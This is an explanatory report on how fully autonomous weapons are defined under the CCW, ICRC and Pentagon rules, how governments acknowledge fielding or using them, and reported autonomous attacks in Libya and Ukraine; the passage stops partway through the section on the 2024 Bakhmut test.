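# Governments Admitting to Fully Autonomous Weapons, and the Effect on Arms Races

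## What a fully autonomous weapon is, and what targeting authority means

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. People also call it a fully autonomous weapon or, in newspapers, a killer robot. It may be a drone, a missile or a gun mounted on a ship. Anews notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that some of these weapons use no artificial intelligence and that many military drones are not autonomous.

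States discuss rules for fully autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule, as Khaama Press explains in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

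Governments rarely admit publicly that they have fielded or used an autonomous weapon, and a common worry is that the first admission would push rivals to field their own. Whether a government has anything to admit depends largely on how it defines an autonomous weapon.

### The steps of an attack

Armed forces treat an attack as a chain of steps. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes NATO's version in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). NATO's chain starts with political guidance on which kinds of target commanders may consider and ends with a last positive identification just before firing. This section uses a simpler chain of six steps, with the example of an army that wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers.

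1. Find: a camera or a radio receiver picks up an object at the edge of a wood. Software can scan the incoming images for such objects.
2. Identify: a person or a program works out whether the object is a launcher or a lorry. Software does this by comparing it with stored examples.
3. Select: out of everything found so far, this launcher becomes the one to attack.
4. Approve: a person with the authority to do so checks that the strike is lawful and worth making, and permits it.
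5. Strike: the weapon flies to the launcher and explodes. Software can steer it there.
6. Assess: a drone looks at the result, and the chain may start again. Software can compare the pictures from before and after.

Software can find, identify and strike targets and assess the results without making the weapon autonomous, as long as a person selects the targets. When software selects them, the commander cannot approve each attack individually, because he does not know which target the software will choose. Instead, he gives an earlier and broader approval at activation, for example to attack any launcher in a particular wood rather than one specific launcher.

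Even then, people still do part of the work of identifying and selecting targets. As Sari points out, they choose the criteria for a target, build the target profile (the stored description that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect) and set how close a match has to be. The machine takes over only the last part, applying that general description to a particular object.

### The Red Cross and Pentagon definitions

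The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention (paraphrased in Outlook India, 2026). Their sensors detect things like heat, shape, speed or movement, and software checks the readings against a target profile. The user may therefore not know precisely what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

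The American definition is very similar. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no practical difference. The definition also includes weapons that a supervisor can override, provided they can select and engage targets without the supervisor's input.

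The same glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An officer who sends a missile at a particular column of tanks has selected the target, but if he sends it to attack any tanks of a given model that it meets, software selects the targets and the weapon is autonomous.

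Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Pentagon classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the chance that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how carefully the crew fires, which an outsider cannot check by examining the missile.

### What the CCW experts agreed in September 2026

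For most of the debate there was no agreed international definition. The CCW's expert group settled on one, at least on paper, when it adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told the treaty's members that the work had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The definition, which diplomats prefer to call a characterization, is in paragraph 25 of the report.

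The chair's June draft, which the Lieber Institute article quotes, covered any weapon whose built-in technology could "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator stepping in. By the last day the key words were "is capable of". Before the adoption the chair read into the record how the group understood the paragraph, and a United Nations transcript (machine-made, so not an official record) preserves the reading:

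- Capability decides. The purpose for which engineers designed the system is irrelevant, and so is its primary function. The group had considered proposals in those terms and did not adopt them.
- If people fix a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system falls under the characterization.
- A "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, for example a formation they have identified.

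This puts the border in almost the same place as the Pentagon does. The main difference is the extra verb, "identify". The 2024 draft had only "select and engage", and Article 36 (2024), a British campaign group, welcomed that draft as close to the ICRC's scope. The drafters later added "identify", dropped it in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari wanted it out, partly because a government could give a person a token part in identification and then declare that the weapon falls outside the definition, since it doesn't do all three things alone. The verb seems to have survived, since the chair used all three in his final explanation. His insistence on capability narrows this loophole but probably doesn't close it.

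The paragraph is also not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that it is descriptive and leaves future understandings open. An earlier draft, the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), expressly mentioned the possible exclusion of certain types of systems. A navy may still get its ship defences excluded. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft paragraph workable and warned states not to reduce its scope.

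### Definitions that almost nothing meets

China and the United Kingdom have at times defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. In a 2018 position paper for the CCW experts, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it runs without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, its effects are indiscriminate, and it learns by itself, extending its functions beyond what people expected. A weapon with all five would be close to useless to any commander, because he could not aim it or call it back.

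The British Ministry of Defence instead reserved the word "autonomous", in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, for systems able to understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action from that understanding. It classed anything less as "automated". Under this definition, a missile that searches an area for radars and picks one was only automated, however little say a person had in its choice, because it does not understand what its commander is trying to achieve.

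Both definitions can be defended as attempts to describe future machines, though they leave existing ones without a name, including weapons that already do what most people object to. Both governments welcomed the September 2026 report, whose test is far easier for a weapon to meet. This is some evidence that their positions are shifting, but it does not oblige either government to use the new wording at home.

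### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often classify weapons by how much control a person has over their attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop attacks once the weapon is active.

The terms are useful but imprecise. Outlook India notes that they are not universally agreed legal categories, and that the real degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how it is deployed and whether the operator can step in before the attack. A supervisor with two seconds to press a stop button counts as on the loop but has little real control. The terms also don't match the definitions of an autonomous weapon. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon with a human on the loop is already autonomous, so a minister who promises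 that people will "supervise" every weapon has not ruled out autonomous ones.

Terminal guidance software is regularly confused with autonomous weapons. It steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. With the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine, a person selects the target and the drone completes the attack by itself, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Ukraine's defence ministry gives a similar account of its newer interceptor drones, whose operators choose the incoming aircraft and order the engagement. To someone on the ground, the last seconds look the same as an autonomous attack, because the person chose the target earlier, possibly from kilometres away. The wreckage may not show that a person made that choice.

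A decision-support system finds or recommends targets but does not attack them. Even if it does most of the analysis for an attack, it falls outside every definition above as long as a person approves the strike. That person might approve the strike without checking the recommendation, which is a serious concern about how people use the system but would not make the system a weapon.

### Targeting authority

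When a commander activates an autonomous weapon, he gives it targeting authority, which is permission to decide which object or person to attack within limits set before launch. The three most important limits are the area where the weapon may attack, how long it may do so, and the types of target it may attack. The 2025 draft from the CCW experts listed all three and added a fourth, the number of attacks a system may make on its own. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must break off the attack or get new input from its operator.

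Knowing what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long is more informative than knowing whether it counts as autonomous. A weapon that may attack warships in one empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes and one that may attack any vehicle in a province for a day are both autonomous under the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions. A commander using the first can foresee nearly everything that might happen, while a commander using the second has to guess about traffic, refugees and ambulances.

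Lawyers disagree about whether a person can meet all their legal duties when they grant this authority. The ICRC holds that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every possible strike will be lawful, over the whole area and period of its use. The ICRC calls for strict limits because no honest user could be that sure under loose ones.

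Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks this cannot work as stated. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the particular thing he is about to hit is a military objective. A commander can decide in advance that rocket launchers are fair targets, but until the weapon's sensor detects an object, no one can check whether that object is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. Part of the checking therefore happens after launch, and if the weapon selects its own target, only the machine is there to do it. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which loses the time that autonomy was meant to save. It can make the judgment itself, but present systems cannot judge how much civilian harm would be excessive. Or it can break off the attack whenever such a question comes up, which makes it less useful.

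Sari seems right on the narrow point that matching an object to a profile is part of verifying it, and that this happens late. How much this matters again depends on the limits. There is little for the machine to get wrong in the empty stretch of sea, but a great deal in the province, where the authority a commander hands over includes much of the judgment the law expects of him.

### Five cases

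The table applies the definitions to five weapons. The ship's gun is a system like the American Phalanx, which can fire on incoming missiles automatically. The radar-seeking weapon is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it finds or receives a target. Israel's Harpy is the standard example. Its users can launch it without any information about where radars are. It circles, compares the signals it receives with a stored library of hostile radar signals, dives on a match, and aborts the attack if the radar switches off.

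| Weapon | Human and loop | ICRC | US directive | CCW experts, 2026 | UK 2017, China 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Out | Yes, read literally | Does not apply to mines | Doubtful | No |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | On | Yes | Yes, operator-supervised | Yes | No |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a target a person chose | In | No | No, semi-autonomous | No, if it can do nothing more | No |
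| Drone sent to a place where it picks the object | Out, unless someone can stop it | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |

Landmines are hard to classify. A landmine attacks without anyone's approval, and its pressure plate is a crude sensor whose target profile is weight alone, so it qualifies as an autonomous weapon if the ICRC's definition is read literally. The Pentagon excludes mines by name. The CCW wording would cover them only if a pressure plate "identifies" something, which is hard to argue, and mines already have their own protocol.

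The ship's gun is clearly an autonomous weapon, though many people find this counterintuitive because nobody campaigns against it. It shoots at missiles while a crew watches. The Pentagon still calls such a gun autonomous, but exempts it from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The gun also counts as autonomous under the CCW chair's reading, because a defensive purpose doesn't change what it can do.

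His emphasis on capability also complicates the fourth row. A drone might have two modes, one in which a pilot picks the target and one in which software does. If pilots only ever use the first mode, no machine has selected a target, but the drone still counts as an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 as the chair explained it. A government could therefore own, and even use, an autonomous weapon without ever having made an autonomous attack, so we could learn little about its attacks from an honest statement about its weapons, or vice versa.

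The last row will be the disputed one. Outlook India, citing a New York Times investigation, describes a Russian drone that operators directed at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and that apparently used its own software to pick out what were believed to be propane tanks. One reading is that the operators chose a place and the machine chose the target. A defence lawyer would answer that a person chose the station as the target and the software only picked the point of impact, which is terminal guidance. The lawyer might add that the tanks at one petrol station are a specific group. But a group counts only if the personnel had determined it themselves, so the answer depends on what the operators knew and intended when they sent the drone, and only the state that launched it has that information.

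A government could also use the word "fully" to deny that it has such weapons. Transformer's explainer counts no current weapon as fully autonomous, because people still take part somewhere in the process. By that standard, the Harpy isn't fully autonomous either, because somebody has to compile its library and launch it.

Under the Pentagon's definition, a country whose navy has automatic guns on its ships and a store of radar-seeking munitions has had autonomous weapons for as long as it has had that equipment. The same country has none under China's 2018 list or the British doctrine of 2017, so its defence minister could truthfully tell parliament either that it has autonomous weapons or that it doesn't.

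## What counts as a government acknowledging one

An acknowledgement is an official statement by a government that it possesses, has fielded, or has used a given weapon. How much the statement reveals depends on who makes it, what they admit, and whether they say the weapon selects its own targets.

The speaker must be able to commit the government. Ministers, defence ministries, armed services and delegations at the CCW can do this. A manufacturer can't, although the distinction is less clear when the state owns the manufacturer, as Israel does with the maker of the Harpy.

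Officials can admit that their country possesses a weapon, that units have it ready for use (fielding), that the units have used it, or that they have used it against people.

A minister who says that a missile searches an area and picks a tank has clearly admitted to a fully autonomous weapon, even if he never uses the word "autonomous", because he has described the weapon selecting its own target. The word alone is weak evidence, since officials like to use it and it can also describe a drone that only flies its own route.

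### A ladder of admissions

The table arranges possible statements from the weakest to the strongest. They are invented, and all but the first concern the same imaginary drone.

| Step | What the government says |
|---|---|
| Permission | Our forces may use weapons that select their own targets. |
| Possession | We have bought 200 drones that can do this. |
| Fielding | Our brigades at the border have them. |
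| Use | The brigades attacked the enemy with them last week. |
| Autonomous use against objects | The drones themselves selected the tanks they hit. |
| Autonomous use against people | The drones themselves selected the soldiers they hit. |

A government can adopt a policy of permitting autonomous weapons without acknowledging any weapon. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, the British defence minister Luke Pollard told parliament in late 2026 that autonomous weapon systems could reduce risks to personnel and help forces operate in contested areas, and that Britain would seek to use them responsibly. He didn't name any weapon in that account.

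Yet Britain has a missile that arguably qualifies. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the Dual-Mode Brimstone. An aircrew can guide it to a target with a laser or assign it an area instead. In the second case, the missile searches the area for armoured vehicles by radar, reportedly rejecting buses, cars and buildings. A government may therefore say only that it permits fully autonomous weapons when its air force already has one that arguably qualifies.

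The widest gap in levels of acknowledgment is between admitting that a weapon was used and admitting that it was used autonomously. If a weapon has both autonomous and human-controlled modes, a government can announce a successful strike with it and not say whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

The last two steps need a rule for crews, because tanks and radars usually have people in or near them and an autonomous attack on one may well kill someone. The top step is only for weapons whose software selects people as targets. No government seems to have reached it. In November 2026 the news agency DPA reported that experts had so far seen no evidence of fully autonomous weapons in armed conflict (published in Bulgarian by 24 Chasa as *Гутериш настоя за ограничения върху оръжията, способни да убиват без човешка намеса*).

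### Statements that fall short

When an unnamed officer tells a newspaper about a weapon, his government has not committed itself to anything and can still disown him, even if the leak is accurate.

Advertising is unreliable for a different reason, because a company trying to sell a product may exaggerate what it can do on its own, or play down its autonomy if customers are nervous.

Attribution is a claim by someone other than the weapon's user. Ukraine's account of the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia is unusually detailed because air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators had wreckage to examine. An analyst at a Washington think tank called it the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Even if all of this is right, it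 would not amount to an acknowledgement by Russia. DPA's experts, speaking less than three months after the New York Times published its investigation of the strike, were either unconvinced or using a narrower definition.

A government may also refuse to confirm or deny that it has a particular weapon. If it always answers this way, whether or not it has the weapon, the answer doesn't reveal which is true. Rivals will still guess, but they can't treat their guess as the government's stated position.

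### Why outsiders depend on statements

Outsiders can learn a good deal about most weapons without the owner's help. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and observers can see a new tank at a parade. Autonomy is much harder to see because it is a function that engineers can add to a tank, ship or aircraft, as the Dutch peace organisation PAX points out in *Increasing Complexity* (2023).

Full autonomy is often just a setting on a weapon that a person can also supervise. SIPRI found that three Israeli loitering munitions, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, each have two modes. In one, an operator watches through the weapon's sensors and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. In the other, the weapon does everything after launch by itself.

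Azerbaijan's forces used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 and hit six Armenian military targets, reportedly with an operator in control each time. One target was a bus full of volunteers, which supports that account because the autonomous mode appears to be for hunting radars, and a bus doesn't have one. But the targets also included air defence systems, and a witness on the ground could not have told which mode the Azerbaijanis used against those.

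Wreckage sometimes helps show whether a drone selected its own target. The drones in Zaporizhzhia carried cameras but no antenna that an operator could have used to communicate with them. Their computers were also unencrypted, so specialists could read the code that specified what to attack. Investigators can't count on finding such evidence. Encryption would have hidden the code, and an antenna would have proved very little, because a drone with a radio link can still select its own target.

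The United States told the United Nations in 2024 that the legal relevance lies in how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, rather than in how sophisticated it is. On that view, the decisive evidence is in orders, training and procedures, which outsiders see even less often than a weapon's wreckage.

Governments can therefore lie about how autonomous their weapons are without much risk. A government that wants to impress an enemy or sell drones can claim autonomy its weapons lack, and one that fears criticism can insist that an operator approved every strike. Without a captured weapon or a defector, outsiders would struggle to disprove either claim.

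### Automatic guns and missile defences

The clearest acknowledgements concern defences against missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* dates the trials of Phalanx, an American shipboard gun, aboard the USS Bigelow to 1977. Production began a year later, with 23 orders for the US Navy and 14 for foreign buyers.

According to SIPRI, the gun's radar picks up an object, and a computer works out whether the object is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path, and whether its speed is within a set range. The gun engages only objects that pass these tests. The crew can adjust the speed limits by hand.

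The U.S. Navy describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill by itself. The Navy is thus officially acknowledging that it has fielded a weapon that can select its own targets, though it doesn't use the word "select".

The United States has made similar statements about larger systems. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW experts, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as examples of "defensive autonomous weapon systems". Aegis directs the missiles of American warships, and Patriot is a land-based missile defence. Earlier that year, American officials gave the same group a slide show on C-RAM, which defends bases on land against rockets, artillery and mortars. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) referred delegates back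 to those slides. None of these systems has to be in automatic mode all the time. According to SIPRI, Aegis crews keep the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, while the choice of mode on Patriot depends on the threat and how close it is.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counted at least 30 countries that used or were developing defences with an autonomous mode under human supervision. They include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, as well as India, Pakistan, Israel, Taiwan, Chile and New Zealand.

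SIPRI's count two years later was at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, 63 of them with more than one type. The total is higher largely because SIPRI's map also includes "semi-automatic" systems and models as old as the Soviet S-75, which dates from 1957 and was still in use. Scharre and Horowitz counted only systems that can complete an engagement without anyone's approval, though they also included defences mounted on vehicles. Years later, Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* still gave the figure as at least 30, so nobody seems to have repeated the narrower count. The number under that definition is probably well above 30 now, because these systems sell widely.

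The researchers worked out who has the equipment. A government on their lists may never have said publicly that its guns can fire without approval, so neither figure is a count of admissions.

Some defensive systems have been used in combat as well as fielded. Active protection systems sit on tanks and shoot down incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles. SIPRI examined 17 models, and all were designed to run the whole sequence from detection to firing without a person, because a person would be too slow. The best-documented reaction time, for a German system, is under a millisecond. A government that admits to using such a weapon in combat has therefore admitted to autonomous use, at least against objects. Israeli tanks used one called Trophy in Gaza in 2014, and the army reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006.

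### Harpy and weapons like it

Israel developed the Harpy, the radar-seeking loitering munition described earlier, after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had used decoy drones and radar-seeking missiles together to defeat air defences. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the American HARM, a missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew must know of a particular radar before they fire, or they waste the missile. The Harpy flies for at least 2.7 hours, long enough to search a wide area for radars that nobody has located. The longer flight time is enough to move the choice of target from the crew to the weapon, even if the seeker is no more advanced.

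In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find no other weapon of this kind in service, though they did identify a different kind with no human in the loop. It was the PMK-2, a Russian and Chinese sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes. In 2017 SIPRI counted four operational loitering munitions, all Israeli, that could find and attack targets on their own.

The Harpy is well known largely because Israel exported it. Scharre and Horowitz take their description of it from the product page of its state-owned manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, and list Turkey, South Korea, India and China as buyers. China has allegedly built its own copy. A state company's product page comes close to an admission of possession, but it isn't a statement about what Israel's own forces have fielded, let alone how they have used it.

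Other countries tried to build similar weapons, with less success. In the 1980s the United States had a loitering anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which it withdrew in the 1990s. From 1990 to 2007 it worked on LOCAAS, a small munition meant to search for tanks. Germany worked on a system called Taifun and Britain on one called BLADE. None of these three projects got beyond research and development. SIPRI blames technical trouble and cost, but also the controversy over letting a weapon choose its targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

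These cancellations left Israel with most of the market, at least for a while. By 2022 the producers of increasingly autonomous weapons had grown in number and variety, according to *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a report by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban.

### South Korea's sentry guns

South Korean companies have built two gun turrets that detect people by camera and heat sensor. Samsung finished the SGR-A1 in 2006, and a smaller firm, DODAAM, finished the Super aEgis II in 2010. Both were candidates for the Demilitarized Zone along the border with North Korea. They are the most worrying weapons in this section because they target people and their sensors can't tell a soldier from a civilian.

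Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could fire without permission. Scharre and Horowitz found some that said it had a supervised autonomous mode and others that said a person had to authorise every shot. SIPRI agreed with the second group, reporting that the gun could only alert an operator, who then took over, questioned the intruder through a loudspeaker and decided whether to fire. It also reported that each gun needed at least an operator and a commander.

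Sources disagree even about the gun's location. American news outlets reported in July 2010 that armed robots had started duty in the Demilitarized Zone. SIPRI says that South Korea never fielded either gun there, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone, though the army tested the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq. Observers who disagree about where a large fixed gun stood have little chance of establishing which mode it was in.

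The Super aEgis II shows how easily the mode can change. DODAAM originally designed the gun to do everything alone, including warning anyone it detected. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company revised it to offer three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the most restrictive mode, an operator must enter a password to enable firing and then give the order to shoot. DODAAM reportedly exported the gun to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it guards air bases and other sites.

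According to DODAAM, every customer had chosen the mode with a human in the loop. This may well be true, since the customers had asked for it. But only the manufacturer has said so, and a customer who changed the setting would have no obvious reason to announce it. On the ladder, the Korean guns count as possession of a weapon that could attack people autonomously, with no official admission that one ever has.

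### Ukraine's interceptors

On 8 June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced on Telegram that a new interceptor drone had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. It targets Shaheds, the attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The manufacturer had taken the interceptor from prototype to combat use in under a year, with support from Brave1, a platform for new defence technology. Ukraine was now expanding the use of such systems.

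The minister said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* that the technology automates 95% of an interception, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. The operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and gives the order to engage. The system then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the Shahed and homes in on it.

News outlets described the announcement in stronger terms. Censor.NET ran the story under the headline *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. *Ukrainian Drones Now Autonomously Down Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) described the interceptors as capable of "autonomously targeting and destroying" the Russian drones. Someone who read only this coverage would classify the announcement as acknowledging autonomous use against objects.

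An acknowledgment should be judged by how the government says it used the weapon, and Ukraine acknowledged using terminal guidance. A figure like 95% automation doesn't show whether the weapon was fully autonomous. If the figure measures time or the number of tasks, the small remainder could include choosing the target, which determines how the weapon should be classified. The interceptor could still meet the CCW experts' capability test if its software can select a Shahed without the operator, but the announcement doesn't establish whether it can.

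The same ministry's later statements were less reassuring. In September it said that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, the Hindustan Times reported. In its tests that month, drones had to detect and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. The ministry added that a human makes the decision to use the technology. But a commander who launched a fully autonomous weapon could also say this, because deciding to use the technology isn't the same as choosing the target.

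### Why these admissions caused little alarm

PAX notes that Phalanx and similar systems have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz give the usual reasons. These systems protect bases and vehicles with people in them, and they attack missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than people. Their operators watch them in real time and are close enough to physically switch them off.

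This fits Phalanx fairly well, though each part needs qualification. The current version can also engage helicopters and small fast boats, which have crews. Supervision can come too late, as Scharre and Horowitz accept, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft with the batteries' crews present. People can also misread a system that is working, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although Aegis correctly showed that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency.

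The three reasons fit the Harpy much less well. It is an offensive weapon that flies into enemy territory to destroy air-defense radars, and nobody supervises the original version after launch. The remaining reason, that it attacks objects, applies only weakly because radars tend to have crews. Several countries bought the Harpy with little fuss, so the absence of alarm can't depend on all three reasons.

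One possible explanation is that the Harpy's targets are hard to confuse with anything else. A military radar gives off a signal that few civilian objects share, whereas a tank can look like other vehicles from the air. The armed forces that use the newer Israeli munitions seem to make the same distinction. SIPRI found that they reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and prefer to keep an operator in control against armoured vehicles. This distinction could also help explain why the Harpy survived and LOCAAS, which was designed to attack tanks, did not. Brimstone is a counterexample, because it searches for armoured vehicles and Britain still fielded it.

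Timing probably mattered as well, because the Harpy was already about two decades old when CCW states first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014. It had become familiar through exports and trade magazines, so there was no ministerial announcement that rivals had to respond to. No government had officially admitted that a Harpy had selected a target in war, either. SIPRI expected most states and campaigners to find nearly all existing systems unproblematic, but it suggested loitering munitions as a test case for the CCW because they are offensive and already in use.

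The mild reaction to these weapons is evidence of how governments respond when others admit to having or fielding them, or to letting them fire automatically at incoming missiles, but it is poor evidence of how they would respond to an autonomous attack on people. The closest case is the Super aEgis II, and its prospective buyers themselves asked for a human in the loop.

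## Reported autonomous attacks on people, and why governments stay silent

Three reports describe weapons that may have killed people after selecting their own targets. One concerns Libya in 2020, and the other two concern Ukraine, in 2024 and 2026. No government has confirmed any of them. The evidence is stronger in each later case, but it is incomplete even in the last.

### Libya, 2020

In the spring of 2020 the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back General Khalifa Haftar's forces, which had been trying to take the capital for a year. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country, reported in March 2021 that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The weapons the Panel named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead, which it classed as a lethal autonomous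 weapon. The Panel wrote that these autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

The Panel's account doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone on its own. The Panel attributed the attacks to remotely piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons and didn't determine which had hit which targets. It described how the weapons had been programmed, but not what they did in any particular attack, and it named no victim. Still, after *New Scientist* reported on the passage in May 2021, many newspapers treated it as a report of the first autonomous attack on people.

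The physical evidence showed that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. That was enough for the Panel to establish a breach of the embargo, because delivering one was a violation whether or not anybody launched it. The Panel published no flight log or software that would show which mode the crews had used.

The manufacturer, STM, disputed the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in June 2021 that the drone can't select a target and attack unless an operator presses a button. He probably meant this as a flat denial, but it rules out an autonomous attack only if the operator presses the button to approve a particular target. If pressing it only starts the search, the weapon is autonomous by every relevant definition. STM had also advertised the Kargu as having an autonomous mode.

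Neither Türkiye nor the government in Tripoli seems to have confirmed an autonomous attack. Five years later, *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, still described the Libyan case as a possible autonomous use with no confirmed deaths. The drone was there and may have been able to select targets, but we don't know whether it did so or whether anyone died as a result.

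### The 2024 test near Bakhmut

*New Scientist* was also the first to report, on 10 June 2026, that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a Ukrainian test two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the magazine's source as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone company Aero Center and gave his account at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

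According to Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, which took about ten minutes. They then switched to "Terminator" mode, in which they searched an assigned area and attacked whatever their software recognised. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers two years ago*, 2026). This meant nobody could watch the video and call off an attack.

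If this is right, the commander gave the drones very broad targeting authority. As Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, a human decided that the drones could attack anything they identified inside a set area. Their batteries presumably limited how long they could do so, but there seems to have been hardly any limit on the type of target. Smith points out that this is easier to justify on an emptied stretch of front, where a commander can assume that anyone moving is hostile, than in a city. It is still hard to see how the software would have spared a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

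The physical evidence is thin. No footage of the attack exists, because the drones weren't transmitting. After the test, a Ukrainian unit searched the area with ordinary piloted drones and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". He inferred from the bodies that the ten quadcopters had killed the soldiers. But artillery and piloted drones were killing people near Chasiv Yar all the time, so the soldiers could have died before the test. None of the accounts mentions a check of the same ground shortly beforehand, and nobody seems to have published pictures from the later flight.

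The date Kokhanovskyy gave for the test is a little odd. He placed it two years before he spoke, during a counteroffensive, but Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in the summer of 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking at Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counterattack or been off by a year.

Accounts of his own role conflict:

- AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* has the drones as "his aircraft" and adds that his company has not repeated the trial.
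- Tom's Hardware calls him a drone maker and technology supplier.
- RBC-Ukraine, in *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, follows the technology site Ars Technica and describes Aero Center as a newer company with no connection to the test.
- The Ukrainian site Glavnoe, in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, reports that he wasn't present and that a Ukrainian unit ran the test.
- The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* calls him "an official".

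The last is probably a mistake, since everyone else describes him as a businessman. Smith says he was also a professional gamer and made his money in the games industry. The other accounts are consistent if he was involved in the technology before Aero Center and heard about the result from the unit, although none of them includes this explanation. He told *New Scientist* "We tried it", and "we" could mean a company, an industry or a country at war. The most cautious reading is that he is a well-placed second-hand witness.

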